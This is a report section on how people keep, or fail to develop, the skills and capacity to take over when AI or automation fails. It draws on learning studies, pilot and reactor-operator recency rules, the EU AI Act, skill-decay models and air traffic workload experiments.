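missed learning = unaided score of people who learned without AI − unaided score of similar people who learned with it

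Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainee scores 40 at the start of the year and 55 after a year of working with AI, while similar trainees who worked without it reach 70. Testing her before and after would show a 15-point improvement, but would miss that she is 15 points below what she could have reached. Never having learned a skill is different from losing it, and this matters in a long outage because learning a skill for the first time takes longer than relearning it.

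In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI reduced learning among 52 programmers. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the programmers with AI and 67% for those without. (The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be chance. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three against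 one, and had to fix them by themselves. If they are right, people who use AI get less practice at dealing with errors, a skill they need when its output is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
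| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while those in the first three rows averaged 33%. The people who asked only about concepts also finished in 22 minutes, so it was possible to learn and still work quickly.

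These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to work. Those who wanted to understand the library may have learned more with any tool. The experiment is good evidence that access to AI reduced learning in this setting, but much weaker evidence that telling people to ask for explanations would prevent this. It also covered only about an hour, participants took the quiz straight afterwards, and they had no further need of the library. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect the harm to be greater with AI agents that do the whole task, because people then have even less to do, but they did not test this.

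*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several trials with students, whose results are mixed but show a similar pattern. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. This is firmer evidence than the programmers' habits or the self-reports about fractions, because students were assigned to each version at random.

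The harm can last for weeks. Fan also describes an experiment by Barcaui in which students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower in a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes, however, found that access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had asked the AI to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Fan concludes that the effect probably depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves, but notes that nobody has randomised this directly.

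Workplace tests of how well people perform without AI have to ensure that they don't use it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the people in the no-AI group used it anyway, despite explicit instructions not to. Staff who are sent an online test of their manual skills could do the same, which would lead their employer to overestimate those skills.

Missed learning would be easy to overlook in the seven inexperienced doctors in Norway. They did a large part of their practice with AI while still building their skills. Afterwards they found polyps about as often as before, so there is no sign that they lost any skill. But their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage might have been expected to improve. Pedersen and colleagues had no similar group who trained without AI, so they could not tell whether these doctors had reached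 their natural level or had missed some learning. Trainees for such a comparison will become harder to find as more hospitals adopt the tools.

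## What experience must operators have, and keep up, to run the system unaided?

An operator who must run a process without its AI system needs to have learned the whole job by hand, to have done it by hand recently, and to have practised the abnormal situations in which they are likely to have to take over. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't make up for missing another. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's study had all learned to navigate by radio beacon but no longer practised it, and nearly all made errors. The copilots of Air France flight 447 had many flying hours but no training for the failure they met.

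### Staff who have never done the job by hand

Practice can only keep up a skill that somebody already has. Suppose a claims office had 20 clerks who judged claims by hand before it brought in an AI system, and a fifth of the staff leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there. After five years, about seven of the original clerks remain, and after ten years about two. Even if those clerks forgot nothing, the office would have lost most of its ability to work by hand.

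Their replacements may look experienced, but a clerk who has handled 20,000 claims, each with the software's suggestion on the screen, may never have reached a decision from the documents alone. A refresher course would not be enough for her. Even a colleague who once knew the work may have no time to relearn it when the system fails, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*.

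The obvious remedy is for newcomers to work by hand before they get the AI. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, list several ways institutions keep people involved in the work. Some require trainees to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access, and some grant access in stages. Others keep certain settings free of AI, or make people commit to a judgement before they see the software's. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

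An employee who frames a problem and then hands it to the AI practises only the first part of solving it. Requiring a minimum number of unaided cases gives fuller practice, but a trainee could reach the minimum on routine cases alone. The right number will also differ between jobs, and an office could find it by testing trainees at intervals until their unaided scores stop rising.

Newcomers can get some of this experience through simulation instead of live work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a review of medical education that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work.

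### What the recency rules count

A recency rule requires people to have done a task a set number of times, or for a set time, within a recent period. *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires US airline pilots to have made a set number of recent takeoffs and landings. *Subpart F—Licenses* in the same code requires US reactor operators to have worked a set number of recent shifts and to complete a programme of practice and tests.

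| | Airline pilots | Power reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |
| Return after a lapse | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including a simulated engine failure on takeoff | 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant |
| Abnormal events | Only in the return after a lapse | A set list, some every year and the rest every two years |
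| Test | The check pilot certifies proficiency after a lapse; separate rules cover regular checks | An operating test every year, and a written examination at least every two years |
| Left unmeasured by the count | How much of each flight the pilot flew by hand | How much of each shift the operator spent controlling the plant by hand |

Pilots must make their landings in the type of aircraft they will fly, or in an approved simulator. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely use the simulator to regain their landing currency. The airline rule doesn't cover autopilot use, so a pilot could leave the autopilot on until shortly before each landing and still comply. Unlike the airline rule, *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies to smaller operators, specifies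 that the captain must have made the landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

Three landings in 90 days is also a low minimum, and a pilot can comfortably satisfy a recency rule like this one and still fly imprecisely by hand. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested long-haul captains who, at their recent rate, would have made about ten landings in 90 days. About a quarter of them flew less precisely than their licensing standard requires.

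The reactor rule requires 56 to 60 hours a quarter, or less than five hours a week. This counts all time spent performing an operator's functions, and much of that may be watching when the plant is running steadily. The nuclear rules are stronger because operators must also practise 12 kinds of task and event each year, including starting up the reactor, controlling feedwater by hand, and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. They must practise another 15 every two years. One of these, the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, is the item most like an AI failure.

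Plants have some freedom in how they do this. They can use a simulator, and senior operators get credit for directing the work instead of doing it. The regulator can also approve a different programme if the plant has based it on a systematic analysis of its training needs. But every operator still has to pass the annual test, so a plant does not have to judge competence from hours on shift.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations which rely on people to check AI output could copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular test without the AI, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people have to catch, rather than on hours. This seems better, provided the tests include cases like those people would face if the AI failed.

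### Advice on flying by hand

Aviation regulators have mostly relied on advice to get pilots to fly by hand more often. In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually, both in training and on ordinary flights. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not checked whether airlines had followed this advice and had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

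The auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random. Only two analysed their data to see how much pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to train in manual flying.

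An airline whose pilots had all passed their evaluations could still have little evidence of how well they flew without the autopilot. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during an evaluation, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

Pilots' own reports of how much they fly by hand cannot replace measurements. The auditors noted that 80% of the pilots in the Flight Safety Foundation study said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet as a group they fell short of the licence standard. Some may have overstated how much they practised, and others may have practised with the flight director on, which would not have prepared them for a test without it.

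The FAA replied that a training rule from 2013 already dealt with the problem. The rule required airlines, by 2019, to train pilots in manually flown arrivals and departures, recovery from stalls, and loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that preceded the crash of flight 447. The auditors kept their recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew that this training would be enough. Their findings are more than ten years old and describe what the FAA and the airlines failed to measure, so they don't show how well US pilots fly today.

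European advice on manual flying is still voluntary. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. It reports that airlines' policies vary widely across Europe. Some require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

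The two regulators differ on how much pilots should practise with passengers on board. EASA notes that FAA guidance from 2022 raises the possibility of extensive manual flying in normal operations, but it wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first, including the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. It also asks them to monitor flight data for loss of precision. EASA's caution is reasonable, since practice on a live flight carries some risk. But it still allows the most restrictive policies, and practising only in quiet conditions may not prepare pilots for busy moments, when Casner's pilots made most of their speed errors.

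### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the design of a high-risk AI system must let people oversee it effectively and help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

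Gan and Gan observe that the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain that competence when the AI does the routine work. Nor does it specify how anyone should verify their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable. Overseers may also know enough to supervise a system but not enough to replace it. For example, a nurse may know enough to distrust a risk score and switch the software off, but not enough to rank 30 patients by risk herself.

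Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are part of regulated products.

Even then, a system already on the market before the relevant date stays exempt from the two articles unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The articles also do not apply directly to some products, including machinery and aircraft. The Commission must write the content of Article 14 into the separate rules for machinery, but it does not have to carry over Article 26.

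A duty on "AI literacy" already applies, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty would do little to prepare staff for takeovers in any case, because a course on how a model works doesn't teach a clerk to judge a claim without the model.

### How much skill does a target require?

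An organisation could base its requirements for operators on the result it needs instead of on hours of experience. Gan and Gan propose a way to do this for error-finding work, such as reviewing software changes or checking claims. In their model, an AI checker and human reviewers both look for errors until the checker stops working. The organisation decides what share of errors its people must catch alone, then works out how skilled they have to be.

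They measure skill with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which psychologists use to describe how well somebody tells two things apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that they flag. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0. The formula uses both rates because a reviewer who flagged every case would catch every error without any skill. A reviewer who flagged cases at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of 0.

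Suppose the organisation wants its people to catch 90% of errors while flagging no more than 5% of sound cases. Then

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.2816 − (−1.6449) ≈ 2.926

Gan and Gan then square d′, because in their model the squares from independent sources of evidence add up. The 90% target requires 2.926², or 8.56. In their example, people with no training in the task already have 0.25, enough to catch about 13% of errors, so training and practice have to supply the other 8.31, which Gan and Gan call capability. A team that catches 50% of errors has a capability of only 2.46. Going from 50% to 90% takes about 3.4 times as much capability to catch 1.8 times as many errors.

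Accepting more false alarms makes the target easier to meet. If people may flag 20% of sound cases, catching 90% of errors requires a capability of 4.26, about half as much. But somebody has to deal with the extra cases. Among 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, 190 sound claims would be held up instead of about 48.

An organisation can estimate its staff's d′ by giving them cases with known answers. Where real errors are rare, it can plant some, but the result then covers only the kinds of error it thought to plant. With 100 wrong cases and 100 sound ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for the team that catches half of all errors. A test of that size can distinguish that team from one that catches 90%. It can't reliably detect a 15% loss of capability, which is what people lose in one period of Gan and Gan's simulation, so a yearly test of that size could miss a slow decline for some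 time.

### Why a promise to retrain is not enough

Operators' skill also has to last until training takes effect. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, an organisation starts training people as soon as an outage begins, but the training takes four periods to have any effect. Meanwhile, staff lose 10% of their capability each period. The table compares an organisation that starts with exactly the capability it needs, set at 1, with one that starts with more.

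| Time since the outage began | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 periods | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 period | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 periods | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 periods | 0.729 | 1.000 |

The existing staff have to meet the standard at all four of these points, during which their capability shrinks three times. The starting amount is therefore

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

To meet the target of catching 90% of errors, staff should therefore be able to catch about 96% when the outage begins. If they could catch only 90% then, they would catch about 81% three periods later.

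The 10% is hypothetical, but it is not absurd if a period is a month. The 2025 meta-analysis of procedural skills estimated that people lose half of the accuracy they gained from training after about 6.5 months without practice, or about 10% a month if they lose the same proportion each month. The comparison is rough because that research measured accuracy on skills with a physical component, not capability as Gan and Gan define it.

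The assumption that people gain nothing from working by hand during the outage is harder to accept. A clerk who judges claims unaided every day is practising, so her skill should stop fading and may well improve. Gan and Gan recognise that such practice would reduce the reserve an organisation needs. How much it helps probably depends on feedback, since people learn little if they never find out which errors they missed. The reserve needed also depends on how long the outage lasts. If it lasts an afternoon, staff need hardly any skill above the standard itself.

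The formula becomes impractical when training is slow. If training a new checker took 24 months and the existing staff's capability fell by 10% a month, the organisation would have to start with about 11 times the capability it required. No organisation could do that, so for skills that take years to learn, the only realistic options are to keep people practising all along, have a second system, or stop the work.

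### How a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan also simulated how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. The organisation can pay for training, or reserve some routine work for people to do by hand, which takes time. It weighs the money and time against the harm from errors that nobody catches. The simulation compares three organisations that differ only in how good their AI checker is. In each, the checker fails after working for a long time.

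| AI checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

At the start of an outage, people who had been working with the strongest checker catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for those who had the weakest. A skilled reviewer adds little when the checker already finds almost everything, so the organisation stops paying for practice, even though its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error. Over the long run, it misses fewer errors than the organisation with the weakest checker (8.8% compared with 15.0%), but during outages it misses more (41.3%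 compared with 23.0%).

All of these figures come from a model with invented parameters, not from observations of real staff. They show that a better tool could leave people less prepared, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is. They also depend heavily on several of the model's assumptions.

The simulated checker is unavailable 20% of the time, which is much more than most organisations would tolerate from an AI system. Making outages rarer would not preserve people's skill in the model, because the organisation would have even less reason to maintain it. The model also assumes that new training takes effect after one period, so recovery would be slower in a job that takes longer to learn. Real organisations often bear only part of the harm, since a patient or customer bears the rest. When Gan and Gan made the organisation with the middle checker bear 30% of the harm,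 its people caught 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%.

Other assumptions may make the model too pessimistic. It treats human skill and the AI checker largely as substitutes, but in some jobs a better tool makes an expert more valuable, because only an expert can interpret what it finds. Organisations would then have a reason to keep their experts in practice. Cheap and effective exercises could also replace the routine work that people no longer do. The fall in detection among Polish doctors after they began using AI in colonoscopy is consistent with the model but doesn't test it. Gan and Gan propose testing it with a trial in which teams get a checking tool in random order and researchers repeatedly measure their performance without it.

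An organisation can also set a minimum level of human skill, even if that raises its average costs. In the simulation, requiring that people always be able to catch at least half of all errors adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already meet the requirement. With the strongest checker, it raises the combined cost of errors and upkeep by about 15%. An organisation whose worst errors would come during an outage might find that increase worthwhile.

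### Whom would an employer keep in practice?

Singh and colleagues also treat unaided skill as an investment, but they ask which workers an employer would invest in. In their model, staff are worse at the task than the AI is when it works. Involving them in the work therefore lowers output now, but it builds skill for the times when the AI fails. Staff lose skill when the AI does the work and gain it when they are involved. The share of the work they must be involved in to stay at the same level is

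share needed = erosion rate / (learning rate × failure rate + erosion rate)

In one illustration, the learning rate is 0.5 and the erosion rate is 0.3. People then have to be involved in 63% of the work to keep their skill if the AI fails 35% of the time, and in 98% if it fails 1% of the time. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the same idea to radiology and calculates that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive input from AI.

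These large numbers assume that people learn mainly when the AI fails, as *The Institutional Window* acknowledges of its own calculation. That assumption fits poorly with a radiologist reading an ordinary scan unaided, since she is practising whether or not the AI would have been right. If every case taught people as much as a failure does, the share in the example would be about 38%, however reliable the AI was. The truth is probably in between, because routine cases keep up routine skills but do little for rare ones.

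The prediction about incentives from Singh and colleagues' model is more convincing. When staff can't easily change employers, the firm involves them less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need them only rarely. The firm therefore provides less practice just when staff need more of it to keep their skill. How well the AI performs when it works doesn't affect this result, unlike in Gan and Gan's model. There, people still add something by checking alongside the AI, whereas in Singh and colleagues' model they matter to production mainly as a backup.

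If staff can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to gain and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. This would benefit people hired after automation. But if staff can move between employers, firms also use practice to attract workers who want to build their skills. Most of the practice can then go to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, with newcomers getting the least.

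Singh and colleagues derived these results mathematically for two periods and did not test them on real employers. They also assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice. The long-haul captains' imprecise flying makes that doubtful. An employer should therefore schedule unaided work for its experts as well as its newcomers.

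## When does the work after a failure exceed what operators can handle?

An operator with all the right skills can still fail if too much work arrives at once. Workload is the demand of the tasks at hand relative to the attention and time a person has for them. The simplest way to put a number on it counts only time:

workload = time the tasks need / time available

An operator with 45 minutes of work to do in an hour has a workload of 0.75. When the workload is above 1, some of the work has to wait or doesn't get done. The ratio doesn't measure how much attention the work takes. Ten minutes of filing counts the same as ten minutes of diagnosing a fault, although most people could answer the phone while filing but not while diagnosing a fault.

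### How researchers measure workload

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people. In the NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland introduced in 1988, a person rates a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. The person then picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight.

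overall workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

If a clerk rates time pressure at 90 and chooses it in all five pairs that include it, time pressure adds 90 × 5 / 15 = 30 points to her total. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings.

People usually rate their workload after the task, so one number covers both the quiet and the busy parts. If an operator would have rated the first 55 minutes of an hour at 10 and the last five, after a failure, at 95, the average over the hour would be about 17, which suggests an easy shift. Ratings also depend on what the person noticed. An operator who is out of the loop may report a comfortable workload because he doesn't know about many of the tasks he should be doing.

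Researchers can instead give people a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. But the second task adds to the workload it is supposed to measure, and it is hard to justify during a real emergency. The method also can't distinguish a very heavy workload from an impossible one once people stop responding to the light.

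Physiological signs of workload include heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity. Sensors record them continuously, so they can catch a short peak that a rating would average out, but they don't show what caused it. Pupils also widen in dim light, and the heart speeds up with movement and fear, so a frightened operator with nothing useful to do could look overloaded.

None of these methods of measuring workload is good enough alone, and for takeovers, when workload is measured matters as much as how. For example, some experiments found lower workload with more automation, but they measured it while the automation was running, not after it failed.

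### Why one failure creates several kinds of work

When an automated system fails, operators have to take over its work. Somebody also has to find out what went wrong and which of the system's earlier results they can still trust. Alarms go off, and people call to ask what is happening. Operators who are out of practice make clumsy adjustments that they then have to correct.

Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators more than it helps them. She also pointed out that operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays may lose them in an emergency, and then have to gather information in an unfamiliar way when they need it fastest.

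A partial failure can create more work than a total one. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made results worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. The same could happen on a hospital ward where staff suspect that a risk score is wrong. A nurse who works out each patient's risk herself and then compares it with the score does more work than she would if the software were switched off.

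The different kinds of work also add to each other. Time spent on diagnosis delays the cases, the delay brings more calls, and the calls interrupt the diagnosis. Edwards and Lee, who interviewed controllers for a NASA study of how air traffic control degrades, similarly found that the causes of trouble interact and their effects on performance compound.

### Does too little work leave people less able to handle a lot?

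In their malleable attentional resources theory, Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that the amount of attention a person has available shrinks during long periods of low demand. The usual view is that this amount is roughly fixed, so an operator with little to do has plenty in reserve. If Young and Stanton are right, a failure after a long quiet period could overload an operator with work that they would have managed easily on a busy day.

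Suppose an operator normally has 100 units of attention and manual control needs 80 (the numbers are invented). After hours of monitoring, which needs only 20, his attention has shrunk to 50. When the system fails, the demand returns to 80, and he is overloaded until his attention recovers.

Young and Stanton tested the theory in a driving simulator, with conventional automation controlling speed, steering or both. Drivers also judged pairs of rotated figures on a second display whenever they felt they had time. They made fewer correct judgements per second of looking at that display when automation did more of the driving, although the usual view is that they would have had more attention to spare.

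The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the drivers had less attention available. They may have looked at the figures more slowly because they had plenty of time, in which case they could have sped up when necessary. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by paying drivers for fast answers. If their attention had shrunk, the money should make little difference.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that vigilance, or watching for rare signals, is hard mental work. Part of their evidence was that people who do it report high workload and stress. An operator who has been monitoring a machine all night may therefore be tired rather than underloaded. In that case, the employer should provide a break instead of the extra activity an underloaded operator would need.

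Low workload did no visible harm in the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, where people did best when they only had to watch the engine readings. However, the sessions were short, so they provide little evidence of how operators perform at the end of a quiet twelve-hour shift.

Other experiments have changed the workload suddenly. In one, reported by Cox-Fuenzalida in 2007, people did worse on a monitoring task after its pace rose and also after it fell. Shrinking attention could explain the decline after the rise but not the one after the fall, when people had attention to spare, so part of the difficulty probably lies in adjusting to any abrupt change. Most of this research used simple laboratory tasks, and it doesn't reliably show how much a quiet shift reduces the workload a professional can handle.

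### When cases arrive faster than people can clear them

Even an alert, fully practised operator can fall behind when automation fails, because automation lets an organisation accept more work than its staff could do by hand. Organisations often buy it for this reason. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a US expert panel, lists the airlines' wish for more airspace capacity and possible reductions in staffing among the pressures to automate. An organisation that has used automation to take on more work or cut staff may have too few people as soon as the system fails.

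The staff's manual capacity, or what they can do per hour without the system, determines how fast a backlog grows:

manual capacity = number of staff × 60 / minutes per case

backlog growth per hour = cases arriving per hour − manual capacity

Suppose an office receives 40 insurance claims an hour and the AI system that normally settles them fails. A clerk needs 4 minutes to judge a claim by hand, so each hour's claims require 160 minutes of staff time. One clerk can clear only 15 claims an hour, so the backlog grows by 25 an hour. After two hours, 50 claims are waiting. If she takes them in order, the next one to arrive will wait 3 hours and 20 minutes before she starts on it.

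Now suppose the clerks are out of practice and need 6 minutes per claim.

| Clerks | Cleared per hour at 4 min | Backlog growth per hour | Cleared per hour at 6 min | Backlog growth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | up to 45 | none | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | up to 60 | none | 40 | none |

One clerk would fall behind even without any loss of skill, which only makes the backlog grow slightly faster. With three clerks, the loss of skill determines whether the office can keep up. If they still take 4 minutes per claim, they have a combined 20 minutes an hour to diagnose the fault and answer the phone. If they take 6 minutes, they fall behind by 10 claims an hour even if nobody calls.

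Four clerks who each take 6 minutes per claim can clear 40 claims an hour, which is just enough to keep up if they have no other work. If one decision in ten is wrong and has to be redone, the average claim takes about 6.7 minutes, counting the repeats that are also wrong. The four clerks can then clear only 36 an hour, and a backlog builds that a manager who measured only speed would not have predicted.

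Calls about waiting claims can overwhelm an operator who would otherwise keep the backlog steady. For example, the single clerk from earlier, who needs 4 minutes per claim, might also receive a one-minute call each hour for every claim waiting at the start of that hour.

| Hour of the outage | Time spent on calls | Claims cleared | Waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 min | 15 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 min | about 9 | about 56 |
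| 3 | about 56 min | about 1 | about 95 |

By the third hour, the clerk spends almost all her time explaining why she is late. She is as skilled as she was at the start, and the claims are no harder. A one-hour drill would not have shown this problem.

The arithmetic assumes that claims arrive evenly and that the clerk works at a constant pace. Real claims arrive in bunches, so queues form even when average capacity is slightly higher than average demand. Clerks under pressure may also work faster by checking claims less carefully, which keeps the queue short but leads to more mistakes. An organisation that monitors only its backlog could mistake the short queue for good performance.

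### Air traffic at two and three times the normal level

Air traffic control shows what happens when a backlog has a deadline. Unlike most claims, two aircraft on course to meet in eight minutes can't be left until tomorrow. The best evidence comes from an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center in August 2007. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes it in detail.

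The nine participants were four recently retired controllers and five students who knew about aviation. Their only job was to resolve conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that software predicted would come too close. In the manual condition, they tried out a new route or altitude on the screen and sent it to the aircraft electronically. In the interactive condition, they could also ask an algorithm for a solution. In the fully automated condition, the algorithm resolved the conflicts alone.

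The algorithm chose an aircraft and a manoeuvre, calculated a route that the aircraft could fly, and checked whether the route created another conflict. If it did, the algorithm tried the next manoeuvre on its list. Unlike modern AI, the algorithm did not learn from data.

Participants worked in 30-minute sessions with about the traffic of that day (30 aircraft), twice as much or three times as much. Homola (2008), a shorter paper on the same experiment, gives the approximate number of conflicts at each level. A separation violation means that two aircraft passed within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes.

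| Average per 30-minute run | Normal traffic | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts to resolve | 6 | 42 | 90 |
| Violations, manual | 0.06 | 1.81 | 28.19 |
| Violations, interactive | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Violations, fully automated | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| Workload rating, manual | 1.05 | 2.57 | 5.12 |
| Workload rating, interactive | 1.01 | 2.06 | 2.88 |

The work grew much faster than the traffic. Each aircraft can conflict with every other, so what matters is the number of pairs:

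pairs = aircraft × (aircraft − 1) / 2

Thirty aircraft form 435 pairs, 60 form 1,770 and 90 form 4,005, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In these scenarios, conflicts grew even faster, to 7 times the normal number with double traffic and 15 times with triple.

On average, a new conflict arose every five minutes with normal traffic, every 43 seconds with double and every 20 seconds with triple. In 16 manual runs at each level, participants had one violation with normal traffic, 29 with double and about 450 with triple. Someone who needs 40 seconds per conflict would just keep up with double traffic but could resolve only half of the conflicts with triple, which would explain why performance collapsed instead of declining gradually.

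These figures leave out the participant who coped worst, a retired controller whom Homola excluded from most of the analysis for giving up both manual runs with triple traffic. Participants gave up a run four times in total, always in this condition.

Overload also led to cruder solutions. With triple traffic, sideways route changes added an average of 11.6 nautical miles to a flight when participants worked manually and 5.7 when they could consult the algorithm. A long detour keeps an aircraft in the airspace longer, giving it more chances to encounter other aircraft.

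In the double-traffic runs, participants rated their manual workload at 2.57 out of 7, well below the middle of the scale, even though almost two pairs of aircraft per run came too close together. A manager who relied on these ratings would have wrongly concluded that participants had plenty of capacity left.

Nothing failed partway through these runs. Participants in the manual condition knew from the start that they would be working by hand, so they had followed the traffic all along and had no fault to diagnose. The software also kept detecting conflicts for them. A real outage at the same traffic level could be harder in these respects. It could also be easier in others, because the participants had only a few hours of training with the tools, some had never been controllers, and nobody could split the airspace among more people, as a control centre might. The experiment is therefore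 strong evidence that traffic can reach a level that people can manage only with automation, but weaker evidence about where that level lies.

Working with the algorithm did not guarantee a comfortable workload either. The shorter paper judged triple traffic "somewhat manageable" in the interactive condition but said it would fail the "spill your coffee" test, presumably meaning that a controller who stopped to clean up a spill would not be able to catch up.

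In 1998, the National Research Council panel recommended that developers model how controllers would recover from a failure in dense traffic. As an example of how unpredictable such failures can be, the panel described a construction worker who cut the power to the New York approach control centre with a mechanical digger. It doubted that any reliability analyst would have foreseen this.

### Missing a conflict at a manageable workload

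Controllers can fail to cope because of inaccurate automation as well as heavy traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of free flight, a concept in which pilots choose more of their own routes. An automated aid pointed out potential conflicts. When it was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

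The controllers could find that conflict by hand, so the traffic had probably not overwhelmed them. More likely, they were relying on the aid to find it. The 2014 meta-analysis of degrees of automation took its data on controllers from the same study, and it recorded no difference in how well they returned to manual work. The two findings are compatible, because a controller who knows the aid is gone starts searching for conflicts, while one who thinks it is still working may not.

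An aid can therefore hide an increase in workload. While controllers trust it, they don't know that a conflict it missed still needs solving. When they discover the error, they have less time to solve that conflict and must also check the rest of the traffic for other missed conflicts.

An AI system could create further work by giving bad solutions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists ways this could happen in its example of air traffic control. The system could solve one conflict and create another, or lack information that the controller has. The controller would then have two problems instead of one, and might also have to cancel an instruction that a pilot was already following.

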